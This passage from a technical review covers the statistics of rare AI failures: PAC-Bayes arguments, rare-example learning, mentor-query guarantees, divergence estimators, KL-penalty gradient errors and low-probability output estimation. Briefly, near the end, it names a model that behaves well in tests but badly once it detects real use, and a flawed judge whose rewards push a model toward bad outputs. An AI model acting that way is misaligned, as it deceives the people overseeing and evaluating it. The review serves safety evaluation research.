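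average risk under Q ≤ average loss on the examples + √{[D(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/(2n)}.

Yao makes two assumptions. The set S of perfectly safe models has probability zero under the prior, and every model outside S has a risk of at least some positive number ε_min. The proof then goes as follows:

1. The average risk under Q is at least ε_min × (1 − Q(S)), because only models in S have a lower risk than ε_min.
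2. By the PAC-Bayes inequality, D(Q‖P) must be finite for a finite dataset.
3. If D(Q‖P) is finite, Q gives probability zero to any set that has probability zero under P, so Q(S) = 0.
4. The average risk is therefore at least ε_min.

Step 2 is wrong because Yao in effect treats the lack of a useful upper bound as a lower bound. The PAC-Bayes inequality gives an upper bound on risk. If D(Q‖P) is infinite, that bound is infinite too, so the inequality is true but gives no information. It does not prevent a learner from choosing Q or imply that the risk is high.

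Ordinary training contradicts step 2. It ends with one setting of the model's weights, so Q gives all its probability to a single point. If the prior P is continuous, it gives that point probability zero, so D(Q‖P) is infinite for any dataset, and the proof would imply that such training is impossible.

Requiring a finite divergence would repair this step, but the conclusion still would not follow, because the second assumption often fails when the first one holds. Suppose each request has a danger score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model should refuse those above 0.5. The model learns a threshold t. Only t = 0.5 is perfectly safe, and it has probability zero under any continuous prior. But a threshold of 0.501 errs on 0.1% of requests, and closer thresholds err on fewer, so there is no ε_min. After a million random examples, placing the threshold midway between the nearest scores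 on either side of 0.5 gives an average error rate of 5 × 10^-7, and more examples reduce it further.

The first assumption is doubtful too. Yao derives it partly from Theorem 5.1, which states that networks that are safe by at least a required margin fill zero volume among all possible weights. To prove this, Yao takes a safe network and changes its weights until the margin is too small. But Yao also states in the proof that the margin varies continuously with the weights. So if a network's margin exceeds the requirement, the margins of all networks with sufficiently similar weights do too, and together these networks fill a positive volume.

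On a digital computer, a network with a billion 16-bit weights has a finite number of possible weight settings, 2^(16 billion). If the prior gives them equal probability, D(Q‖P) is at most about 11 billion nats. With a trillion independent examples, the PAC-Bayes inequality then guarantees that the risk is at most about 7.4 percentage points above the loss on the examples. This guarantee is far too weak to establish safety, but its weakness is not evidence that the risk is high.

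For any finite set of tests, some model passes them all and fails catastrophically elsewhere. This is Yao's Theorem 6.2, which is correct and follows from the same reasoning as the two-world bound. It does not show that training is likely to produce such a model.

### Common examples can narrow the choice

The link between ordinary and rare inputs is usually partial. Ordinary data may narrow the possibilities to a few, and a small number of rare examples can then be enough to choose between them.

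*Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) illustrates this with face detection. From typical photographs, a system can learn that faces have an oval shape, eyes, a nose and a mouth, but it may not learn which of these features are essential, because typical pictures without faces lack all of them. A rare example, such as a watermelon with two dark spots, helps the system learn which features are essential.

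In their model, a share λ of training examples comes from a rare distribution and the rest from a typical one, and the learner should have an error rate of at most ε on both. The number of examples depends on the VC dimension of the set of rules the learner considers, which is the largest number of inputs on which those rules can produce every combination of answers. If this is V, a simple calculation asks for about V/(λε) examples, enough to learn every rule from the rare examples alone. Their theorem replaces this, up to constant factors, with

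[V ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)]/ε + [V₁ ln(1/c) + ln(1/δ)]/(cλ),

where 1 − δ is the confidence. V₁ is the VC dimension of the rules that do well on typical examples, and c is a gap: each of those rules has an error rate on rare examples that is either at most ε or above c.

Suppose V is a million, λ is 10^-6, ε is 1% and δ is 5%. The simple calculation gives 10^14 examples, of which 100 million are rare. Now suppose typical examples settle everything except which of four features a face must have. Then V₁ is 4, and if every wrong answer fails on at least an eighth of rare examples, we can take c to be about 1/8. The first term is 460 million and the second is 90 million. The second term includes only about 90 rare examples, but it still has a factor of 1/λ because the learner has to wait for them to turn up. A developer who could collect those 90 examples directly would avoid the wait.

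The theorem applies to a learner that fits every training example correctly. Low average loss is not enough, because if λ is below ε, a model can get every rare example wrong and still have an average loss below ε. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler also construct a simple two-dimensional problem in which stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, is slow even though the data contain all the necessary information. When one example in a thousand is rare and a geometric parameter is 0.001, about 9,000 examples determine a perfect rule, but stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of a million steps to learn it.

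Their remedy is to draw half of the training examples uniformly and half with weights that increase whenever the model gets an example wrong. They tested it on about 274,000 image crops and held out a tenth of them for testing. Their method reached zero training error after 30 passes through the data, while the standard method still had an error of 0.13% after 14,000. On the held-out images, their method had an error of 0.14%, compared with 0.35% for the standard method. However, they had first removed every image that an earlier network of the same design misclassified, so some network of that design was certain to classify all the remaining images correctly. They also did not report results for rare faces separately.

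Focusing on the worst examples is risky when some labels are wrong. If one label in a thousand is wrong and one input in a million is of the rare kind, wrong labels outnumber rare examples by a thousand to one. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler assume instead that rare examples outnumber wrong labels. One of their safeguards is to take a small random subsample in the hope of leaving out all the wrong labels. In their numerical example, this requires about 4,600 rare examples for every wrong label.

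### Training for the worst share of cases

A developer can try to reduce the average loss over the worst share α of inputs, rather than the loss on the single worst input. In finance, this average is called conditional value-at-risk. Li shows that for losses between −1 and 1, estimating it to within ε takes about 1/(αε²) random examples, up to logarithmic factors, and that no estimator can do substantially better. With ε = 0.1, estimating the average loss over all inputs takes on the order of 100 examples, while estimating the average over the worst millionth takes on the order of 100 million. Random sampling needs that many to include about 100 inputs from the worst millionth.

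Li's result is about evaluating a given model, but the two-world bound shows that training also needs on the order of 1/α examples. If the cipher requests are the fraction α of inputs with the highest loss, a learner that sees far fewer than 1/α random examples has an average loss on those requests of nearly one half in the worse of the two worlds, counting each error as a loss of 1.

Stricter goals require more examples. Li proves that estimating the maximum loss, ignoring events of probability zero, can take arbitrarily many examples, because the inputs that produce it can be arbitrarily rare. A developer might instead want a low average loss under every input distribution within a KL divergence of τ from the training distribution. The number of examples then grows exponentially with τ/ε, since rare inputs can become much more common within a small KL divergence. For distributions within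 a fixed chi-squared divergence, the number grows only as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

### Asking a mentor

A system that recognises an unfamiliar input can ask for help instead of guessing. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that receives a sequence of T inputs. For each input, the agent either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor and copies the mentor's action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to make the product of these probabilities nearly as high as the mentor's. It never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's actions.

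The agent needs some link between inputs. Under the assumption of "local generalization", copying the mentor's action from one input to another a distance d away lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most Ld, for some constant L. Even then, an agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

The proof repeats the two-world argument many times. It divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and no section gives any information about another. Suppose L is 1 and there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, so the agent picks the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each mistake has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe,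 but the agent's chance of completing all the steps without a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would be certain to do so.

But Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that works if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor, and picks a policy at random according to the weights. Before taking the action that policy recommends, it looks for the nearest past input on which the mentor took the same action. If that input is too far away, it asks the mentor. As the number of steps T grows, both the total extra chance of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero. If the class meets a stricter condition, this holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs.

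Such an agent does not need examples of a rare input in advance. It asks the mentor one question when the input arrives, and one is enough whether the input's probability p is one in a thousand or one in a billion. This avoids the need for about 1/p examples, but only if the mentor is available in time and dangerously different inputs are far apart by the agent's measure of distance. A request in cipher may look very similar to a harmless string of letters. Plaut and colleagues show that without some assumption like local generalization, the guarantee is impossible even for simple classes of policies.

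The guarantee also takes effect slowly when inputs have many dimensions. With d-dimensional inputs, the bound on the extra chance of catastrophe after T steps falls as T^(−1/(2d+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor. In ten dimensions, halving this bound takes about two million times as many steps. The bound on the share of questions falls as T^(−1/(4d+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this second bound is still 72% after a million steps in ten dimensions, compared with 10% in one dimension. These are worst-case bounds, so an agent may do much better in practice, but they give little assurance for language models, whose internal representations have thousands of dimensions.

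### When feedback on rare cases is wrong

The mentor guarantee measures the agent against its mentor, so it doesn't help if the mentor is wrong about rare inputs. The two-world bound also assumes that one example reveals the right response. The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies what happens when feedback is unreliable on the hard cases, a share α of inputs.

The feedback consists of comparisons between two actions. On ordinary inputs they are pure coin tosses, which again removes any link between common and rare cases. On hard cases they favour one action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Let γ be the average reward at stake in the hard cases. After n comparisons on random inputs, any learner falls short of the best policy, in at least one world, by an average of at least

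(γ/4) e^(−nακ), with κ = 4ε atanh(2ε).

Here κ is the KL divergence between the two distributions of a single comparison on a hard case. With α = 10^-6 and ε = 0.1, κ is 0.081 nats, and it takes 40 million comparisons to bring the bound down to 1% of γ. The corresponding number for the two-world bound with correct labels was 3.9 million.

Gaikwad then adds an oracle that identifies the hard cases. The learner asks for comparisons only on those and takes the majority. To reduce the average shortfall to 1% of γ, it needs about 230 comparisons, but if one input in a million is a hard case, it has to search about 230 million inputs to find them. The oracle therefore reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of inputs to search. If the oracle recognises only half of the hard cases, the learner has to search twice as many inputs. A developer who can write hard cases needs only the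 230 comparisons, because α then drops out, as p did for the cipher.

Gaikwad's formal definition of the feedback has a problem. Under this definition, a comparison favours the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Suppose the better action is "answer" in the first world and "refuse" in the second. In the first world, comparisons favour "answer" with probability ½ + ε. In the second, they favour "refuse" with probability ½ − ε, so they again favour "answer" with probability ½ + ε. The feedback is identical in both worlds, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. The lower bound remains true but is far too low, and the oracle method's majority vote fails.

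The calculations are correct if comparisons lean towards the better action in both worlds. In that case the feedback is only noisy, and collecting more of it eventually gives the right answer. But people may systematically prefer the wrong response in some rare kind of case. For example, they may prefer a confident answer to a medical question that only a specialist would recognise as dangerous. Collecting more of their comparisons then makes the model more likely to give that response. Writing thousands of examples of the rare case doesn't help if the same people judge them. The developer needs labels from another source, such as specialists, and a small number may be enough.

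## How divergence estimators perform in experiments

Researchers who estimate a divergence usually want an accurate estimate and accept that it has no distribution-free guarantee. They test the accuracy of estimators on artificial data whose true divergence they can calculate. Most of these tests measure mutual information, where p is the distribution of real pairs (x, y) and q is the distribution of pairs with the partners shuffled.

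### How the estimators work

MINE trains a neural network to give each pair a score f and puts sample averages into the Donsker-Varadhan formula, E_p[f] − ln E_q[e^f]. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, so for any fixed f the estimate is too high on average. NWJ, named after XuanLong Nguyen, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan, removes this bias by using a formula without a logarithm:

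D(p‖q) ≥ E_p[f] − E_q[e^(f−1)].

The two sides are equal when f is 1 plus the logarithm of the density ratio. For other choices of f, this bound is never higher than the Donsker-Varadhan bound and is usually lower. Both formulas average an exponential over q, and rare events can dominate that average.

For the model that fails on one input in a million, the divergence of the failing inputs (p) from all inputs (q) is 13.8 nats. If the network has found the ideal score for NWJ, the first term is 14.8. The second term, which is subtracted from it, is the average density ratio in the sample from q, where each failing input has a ratio of a million and every other input has a ratio of zero. With 100,000 draws, the estimate is 14.8 nats if the sample contains no failing input, 4.8 if it contains one and −5.2 if it contains two. Over many samples the estimates average to the true value, but each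 one is off by at least 1 nat.

InfoNCE, which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids such swings by turning the problem into a multiple-choice test. It takes a batch of K real pairs and scores each y against all K values of x. The estimate is the average over the batch of

ln [e^f(x_i, y_i) / ((1/K) Σ_j e^f(x_j, y_i))].

The sum in the denominator includes the numerator, so the fraction cannot exceed K and the estimate cannot exceed ln K. With a batch of 64, the limit is 4.2 nats. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove a tighter limit. If the true value is D nats, InfoNCE gives at most

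D − ln[(e^D − 1)/K + 1]

on average. For a true value of 10 nats, a batch of 22,000 pairs has a ln K of 10, but the estimate is still about 0.7 nats too low. Reducing the error to 0.1 nats takes a batch of about 209,000, and scoring every x against every y then means 44 billion scores.

Ryu and colleagues also propose a correction that adds an extra answer to the test, "none of these is the real partner". This forces the network to learn the density ratio itself instead of the ratio multiplied by an unknown factor. The estimate is then the average logarithm of the learned ratio over real pairs, which has no ceiling at ln K. They tested it on normally distributed data, images and text, with true values up to 10 bits (6.9 nats) and batches of 64, and its estimates were closer to the true values than those of the other estimators. However, it did not improve the features a network learned from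 images. A classifier using those features was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 66.0% for features learned with ordinary InfoNCE, so accurate measurement was apparently unnecessary for learning here.

The SMILE estimator uses the Donsker-Varadhan formula but clips e^f in the second term to between e^−τ and e^τ, for a chosen τ. This reduces the variance but adds bias, and the estimate may exceed the true value even with unlimited data. Wunder, Groß and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* that SMILE remains unstable in general because the first term is not clipped.

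Other methods avoid the exponential average. For example, McAllester and Stratos's difference-of-entropies estimator takes the difference between the cross-entropies of two trained models, and the resulting estimate can be too high or too low.

Diffusion-based estimators use networks trained to remove noise. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MMG*, add random noise to x and train a network to recover x, sometimes with y as a clue and sometimes without. The more y reveals about x, the more it reduces the error. If γ is the ratio of signal to noise, the mutual information is exactly

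½ ∫ [error without y − error with y] dγ,

where the integral runs over all γ from zero to infinity and each error is the smallest possible mean squared error. Suppose x is normally distributed with variance 1, and knowing y reduces the variance to 0.01. The errors are then 1/(1 + γ) and 0.01/(1 + 0.01γ), and the formula gives ½ ln 100, or 2.3 nats. No single draw can contribute a huge density ratio. But a real network does not reach the smallest possible error, and since one error is subtracted from the other, the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

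### Exponential variance

The swings of MINE and NWJ grow quickly with the true value. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that even with the ideal score, the variance of NWJ is at least

(e^D − 1)/n,

where D is the true divergence and n is the number of draws from q. The theorem requires the density ratio to have a finite variance under q. For MINE, they prove the same limit only as n goes to infinity.

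The proof uses the density ratio r = p/q, whose average under q is 1. Its variance under q is E_q[r²] − 1, which equals E_p[r] − 1. The average of r under p is at least e^D, where D is the average of ln r under p. Averaging n draws divides the variance by n.

When the divergence D is 10 nats, e^D is about 22,000, so an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats (a variance of 0.01) requires at least 2.2 million draws. At 20 nats, it requires at least 49 billion.

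The number of draws needed can be much larger than this minimum, because the exact variance of the average ratio is the chi-squared divergence divided by n. In the failing-inputs example, the ratio is constant wherever p is nonzero, so the minimum is exact. For normally distributed variables, the chi-squared divergence is e^(2D) − 1, so a D of 10 nats requires 49 billion draws. A network could reduce the variance by using a score other than the ideal one, but this would loosen the bound.

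Song and Ermon's result is about two particular formulas and does not apply to estimators that avoid the exponential average, whereas the ln N theorem limits what any method can guarantee.

### Early experiments

Song and Ermon tested several estimators on pairs of 20-dimensional normal variables, with batches of 64. In a second task they cubed each component of y, which leaves the mutual information unchanged because the cube can be undone. The results for the second task, at a true value of 10 nats, were:

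| Estimator | Size of bias (nats) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 5.99 | 0.01 |
| NWJ | 4.70 | 3.23 |
| SMILE without clipping | 2.81 | 0.94 |
| SMILE, τ = 1 | 2.16 | 0.30 |
| Separately fitted density models | 3.55 | 1.02 |

InfoNCE gave almost the same wrong estimate every time, just under its limit of 4.2 nats. Its repeated estimates agreed more closely than any other estimator's, so judging by agreement would have made it look the most reliable.

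The method in the last row is closely related to difference of entropies. It fits one model to x, one to y and one to the pairs, then subtracts. Its bias was 0.17 nats on the original normal variables, but cubing y raised it to 3.55 nats because the models were much better suited to the original distribution than to the cubed one.

Nobody knows the true mutual information for real images, so Song and Ermon checked whether the estimates were consistent with each other. They used images of handwritten digits and small photographs, with x a whole image and y its top rows. The estimate should be zero when the variables are independent, stay the same when a processed copy of data already included is added, and double when two independent copies of a problem are combined.

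No estimator passed all three tests. MINE, InfoNCE and SMILE should have doubled their estimates when given two independent images, but when y contained many rows, the second image barely raised the estimates. The fitted density models' estimates almost exactly doubled, but these models failed the other two tests.

Passing the tests would not have proved an estimator accurate either, because one that always reports half the true value passes them all. Song and Ermon accept this because a constant factor does no harm when the goal is to maximise mutual information. But the factor would matter to someone measuring how far real requests are from test inputs.

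### Recent benchmarks

The broadest recent comparison is *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (July 2026), by Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, who build test data in two ways. The first starts with simple variables whose mutual information is known and applies an invertible transformation to each variable separately, which makes the data more complex without changing their mutual information. The second pairs real images by a known rule. For example, if one of ten classes is chosen at random and two images are drawn independently from it, their mutual information is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, provided the class is always recognisable from the image.

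The benchmark included MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE, two versions of a diffusion-based estimator called MINDE, and two older methods based on the distances between neighbouring points. Two of the researchers who created the benchmark had also developed MINDE, but no method performed best in every test.

In one to three dimensions, the nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE and needed much less computation. On raw images of digits, the nearest-neighbour methods did not finish within the time limit. MINE's error on these images was 0.40 nats when the true mutual information was 2.3 nats, and MINDE's was 0.51. When Foresti and colleagues instead linked the images by brightness, with a true value of 5 nats, MINE's error was 2.30 nats and MINDE's was 0.93.

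Compressing the data first made a large difference. When another network had reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE were within 0.03 nats of the true value. One nearest-neighbour method, KSG, was within 0.01 nats, while the other returned zero regardless of the true value. With 512 numbers per image, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE remained accurate, but both versions of MINDE failed numerically.

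MINDE did best when the true mutual information was very high. With 100,000 training examples and 64 components in each variable, it estimated about 100 nats for normal variables that shared 128. When Foresti and colleagues rescaled each component so that its values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimate fell to about 50 nats, although the true value was still 128. The rescaled data stop abruptly at 0 and 1, which is hard for a denoising network to learn. With small samples, diffusion-based estimators tended to overestimate instead.

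Some difficulties in the benchmark also come from the distributions themselves. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.999999 it is 6.56 nats, and an error of one millionth in ρ can make it infinite. Rounding errors can be about this large, and many estimates in the benchmark stopped rising near 6.56 nats.

Rare events cause a different problem. Suppose a channel transmits without error, sending the same symbol 99% of the time and otherwise one of a million other equally likely symbols. The mutual information is 0.19 nats, and about 95% of it comes from the rare symbols. A pair of sent and received symbols has a log density ratio of 18.4 if the symbol is rare and 0.01 if it is the common one. Even if every density ratio were known exactly, averaging their logarithms would take about 8,900 pairs to reach a typical error of 10%. A sample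 of 100 pairs has a 37% chance of containing no rare symbol, and the average would then be 0.01. In experiments with a channel of this kind, Foresti and colleagues found that the difficulty often appeared as bias, because the estimators failed to learn the rare part.

### High values and small samples

Yu and colleagues tested their diffusion-based estimator at true values between about 10 and 15, using three-dimensional normal variables and two transformed versions of them. One variant of their method was the most accurate and clearly better than MINDE, whose estimates were much too low. All methods performed poorly when the transformation twisted the data into a spiral. In one such case, Yu and colleagues estimated a true value of 9.90 as 8.08, 18% too low.

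Which variant did best depended on the true mutual information. On a standard set of 40 tasks, all with low mutual information, a smoother version of the formula succeeded on 39, compared with 35 for MINDE. At high values, smoothing made the estimates too low, and the rougher version did better. A user who doesn't know the true value therefore can't tell which variant to choose.

*MIST* (Gritsai, Richards et al., 2025) trains a network to read a whole dataset and output its mutual information directly. The training data were 625,000 artificial datasets of 10 to 500 pairs each, with known mutual information. The network's mean squared error was at least ten times lower than KSG's on types of distribution seen in training, and about five times lower on other types.

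On the other types, however, more data did not help. The mean squared error was 8.0 for datasets of up to 100 pairs and 8.8 for datasets of 300 to 500, or a typical error of about 3 nats. With 300 to 500 pairs, a classical method based on linear correlations had an error only about 1.4 times as large. MIST also failed two of Song and Ermon's three consistency tests. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in about 80% of cases, roughly twice as often as KSG's.

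Such a network can output an estimate of 30 nats from 500 pairs if the data resemble training examples that had 30 nats. The ln N theorem does not rule this out, because the estimate is not a guaranteed bound. The training set in effect serves as an assumption about the distribution, and the estimate's accuracy depends on that assumption.

The same is true of MINDE's estimate of 100 nats from 100,000 examples. By the earlier argument about lists, the estimator would still return about 100 nats at least half the time if the pairs came from a fixed list of ten billion pairs, whose mutual information is at most 23 nats. A benchmark can show how an estimator behaves on the sources its designers chose, but no benchmark can remove this ambiguity, so the user has to judge whether the new data are similar to those sources.

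### Estimating KL divergence while training a language model

Developers who train a language model with a KL penalty are in a better position, because they can compute the probability of any text under both models. They write the trained model as π and the reference model as π_ref, draw a text y from π, and usually apply one of three estimators that the researcher John Schulman popularised:

- k1 = ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]
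- k2 = ½ (ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)])²
- k3 = ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1

The k1 estimator is the definition of KL divergence applied to one draw. It is unbiased but can be negative. The k2 estimator is never negative but is biased, though only slightly when the models are close. The k3 estimator adds a term to k1 that is zero on average, so it is also unbiased, and it is never negative.

If π is the coin from the start with 90% heads and π_ref is the one with 60% heads, the true divergence is 0.226 nats.

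| Estimator | Value on heads | Value on tails | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.405 | −1.386 | 0.226 | 0.54 |
| k2 | 0.082 | 0.961 | 0.170 | 0.26 |
| k3 | 0.072 | 1.614 | 0.226 | 0.46 |

k3 is a little better than k1 here, but it can be much worse when the reference model often produces texts that the trained model has almost stopped producing. If the first coin lands tails only once in a thousand tosses, the true divergence is 0.503 nats, and k3 is 393 on tails. A sample of 1,000 tosses has a 37% chance of containing no tails. In that case k1 gives 0.510, which is nearly right, and k3 gives 0.110.

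In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) found a similar failure in a real model. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews and drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. With one continuation per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The extreme k3 values often came from negative reviews, which the reference model wrote often and the trained model rarely. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low average to numerical instability, but a sample that missed some of the rarest reviews would also lower it.

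They propose a better estimator using Rao-Blackwellisation, which replaces a random quantity with its average wherever that average can be calculated. The estimator still draws a text, but at each position it adds the exact divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, whereas k1 uses only the drawn token. The new estimator is unbiased, never negative and never has a higher variance than k1. In the film-review experiment it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, which roughly halves the variance. It needs little extra computation, because the model already calculates the probabilities of all possible next tokens to write the text.

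Amini and colleagues also used the new method during training. Across five runs with each estimator, results varied much less with the new method than with k1. They then trained 18 models with each estimator at different penalty strengths. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence, 76% were trained with the new method.

The estimator still depends on which texts the model generates. The exact sum includes a slight difference between the two models on the first token, even for tokens with a probability of one in a million. But if the models differ only after a rare opening, the estimator misses the difference unless a sampled text begins that way.

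### Wrong gradients from correct estimates

Training requires the gradient of the divergence, which is how the divergence changes with each of the model's weights. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating an unbiased estimate of the divergence can give the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes both the estimator's value on each text and how often the model writes that text. Software that differentiates the estimator on texts already drawn captures only the first effect.

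For k1, the first effect is zero on average, so the penalty adds noise and does not hold the model near the reference model. For k3, it is the gradient of D(π_ref‖π), the divergence in the reverse direction. For k2, the biased estimator, it is the correct gradient. Tang and Munos confirmed this in small simulations. When they tried to minimise the divergence by differentiating k1, the divergence rose. Differentiating k3 reduced it, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. Once they added a reward, training with k3 converged to a different model from the intended one.

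They note that the published pseudocode for GRPO and later work based on it differentiate k3 in this way. They also found such errors in open-source training libraries.

A developer can instead subtract the estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number. Reinforcement learning then multiplies this number by the gradient of ln π(y), which captures only the second effect. The results are almost the opposite:

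| Estimator | Differentiated as part of the loss | Subtracted from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Zero on average | Correct |
| k2 | Correct | Gradient of the average of k2, minus the correct gradient |
| k3 | Gradient of D(π_ref‖π) | Correct gradient, minus the gradient of D(π_ref‖π) |

The entries for k2 and k3 in the last column follow because the two effects add up to the gradient of the estimator's average. When the models are close, the two parts of each difference nearly cancel, so these penalties do little to stop the model from starting to drift. Using k3 in both places would give the correct gradient.

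Long texts add another complication. Many programs calculate the penalty separately for each token and differentiate it with the preceding tokens held fixed, which ignores how an early token affects later divergence. Suppose the trained model begins an answer with "Sure", and the rest differs greatly from what the reference model would write. The program penalises each later token but not the choice of "Sure" that led to them. Tang and Munos show that the result is at best part of the correct gradient. Subtracting k1 for the whole text from the reward avoids the problem, because the total then affects the probability of every token.

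The reversed direction can make rare failures much more common. In the earlier example, a flawed judge rewards only bad outputs, which the reference model produces once in a million times. With a penalty weight of 0.136, the best model under the intended penalty produces them 0.16% of the time. If the developer differentiates k3 instead, the penalty becomes D(π_ref‖π). This divergence averages over the reference model's outputs, nearly all of which are good, so it limits only how rare the good outputs can become. With the same weight, the best model under this penalty produces bad outputs 86% of the time. Its divergence from the reference model in the intended direction is 11.5 nats, so a developer who also recorded the average of k1 during training would have a clear warning.

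## Estimating rare harmful outputs by sampling and from model internals

A language model can have a failure probability of one in a million for two different reasons. It may fail every time on one input in a million, or it may fail on any input but only in one answer out of a million, because language models usually pick each token partly at random. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 random prompts and draws 10,000 answers to each. If the model can fail on any input, about ten of these ten million answers will be failures. If it fails only on one input in a million, there is a 99.9% chance that the 1,000 prompts include no failing input and the developer sees no failures. Drawing one answer to each of ten million different prompts would give about ten failures in both cases.

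Wu and Hilton studied rarity over inputs in 2024. Several research groups turned to repeated answers to a single prompt in 2026.

### Searching for inputs

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the model always outputs the token with the highest score, or logit, so only the input is random. The task is to estimate the probability that a random input makes the model output a particular token. The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. Each input was 21 to 34 tokens long, with most tokens drawn independently from a fixed distribution, such as the token frequencies of Spanish text or Python code. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each of eight distributions. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could use about 65,000 model runs, too few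 to expect even the most common targets to appear once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. The simpler one builds its proposal distribution in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of 256 inputs, at first from the ordinary distribution.
2. Use gradients to estimate, for every position and every possible token, how much that token would raise the target's logit.
3. Make the tokens that raise it more likely at that position.
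4. Draw the next batch from the new distribution, and repeat for 256 rounds.
5. Estimate the target's probability from all the batches by the usual reweighting.

This proposal picks each token independently, so it works poorly when the target depends on a combination, such as the last two tokens being the same. The other method gives each whole input a probability proportional to p(x)e^(M(x)/T), where p is the ordinary distribution, M(x) is the target's logit and T sets how strongly the proposal favours high logits. The method can't sample from this distribution directly, so it uses a random walk that changes one token at a time. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard rule for accepting or rejecting each change, ensures that the walk visits inputs in proportion to these probabilities in the long run.

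Both methods fail if they find no input that produces the target. This is a serious problem in one case Wu and Hilton have in mind, a model that behaves well in tests but badly once it detects that it is in real use. A developer could define an input distribution that gives every possible input some probability, but might never find the inputs that trigger the bad behaviour.

### Extrapolating from activations

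Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition can give an estimate without finding any triggering inputs. It uses activations, the numbers a model computes between input and output, specifically the 512 from which these models calculate their logits in the last step.

1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record these activations. Rescale them so that different directions are uncorrelated.
2. Starting from the average activation, find the direction of the nearest point at which the model would output the target.
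3. Split each recorded activation into the part along this direction and the remainder.
4. Combine the part from every run with the remainder from every run. This gives n² artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target.

Suppose the model outputs the target only when the part and the remainder are both unusually high, and each is independently high in one run in 10,000. The true probability of the target is then 10^-8, so 65,536 runs will almost certainly not include one where both are high. But about seven runs will have a high part, and about seven others will have a high remainder. Pairing every part with every remainder gives 4.3 billion combinations, and both will be high in about 43 of them, which is the correct share of 10^-8.

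At best, the method therefore needs about 1/√p runs for an event of probability p, while ordinary sampling needs 1/p. For p = 10^-9, that is about 32,000 runs instead of a billion. Wu and Hilton calculate that if both quantities are normally distributed but one matters twice as much as the other, the number of runs rises to p^(−5/9), or 100,000 in this example. If only one of them matters, the method is no better than ordinary sampling.

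The assumption of independence is the method's weak point, because rescaling only removes correlation. In the example, the part and the remainder might never be high in the same run, making the true probability zero, or they might both be high in one run in a million, a hundred times as often as the estimate implies. In either case, there is at least a 93% chance that none of the 65,536 runs has both high, and the developer could not then tell the two cases apart. When Wu and Hilton used many more runs, the method's accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling. They attribute this shortfall to the independence assumption.

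They scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero when the estimate is exact. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

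The constant guess stands in for ordinary sampling, which would almost always have given an estimate of zero. The best result on the largest model was 1.48. A method would get that score if its estimates were always 11 times too high, or always about four times too low.

This ranking depended on an adjustment to the estimates. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every method's estimates through a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which someone measuring a real failure does not have.

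### Multilevel splitting and the cost of underestimating

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment, using the same models and input distributions and a loss that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling came last. For the rarest targets, it often found no triggering input, so its estimate was zero. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the published code for quadratic logit decomposition, which improved that method's results.

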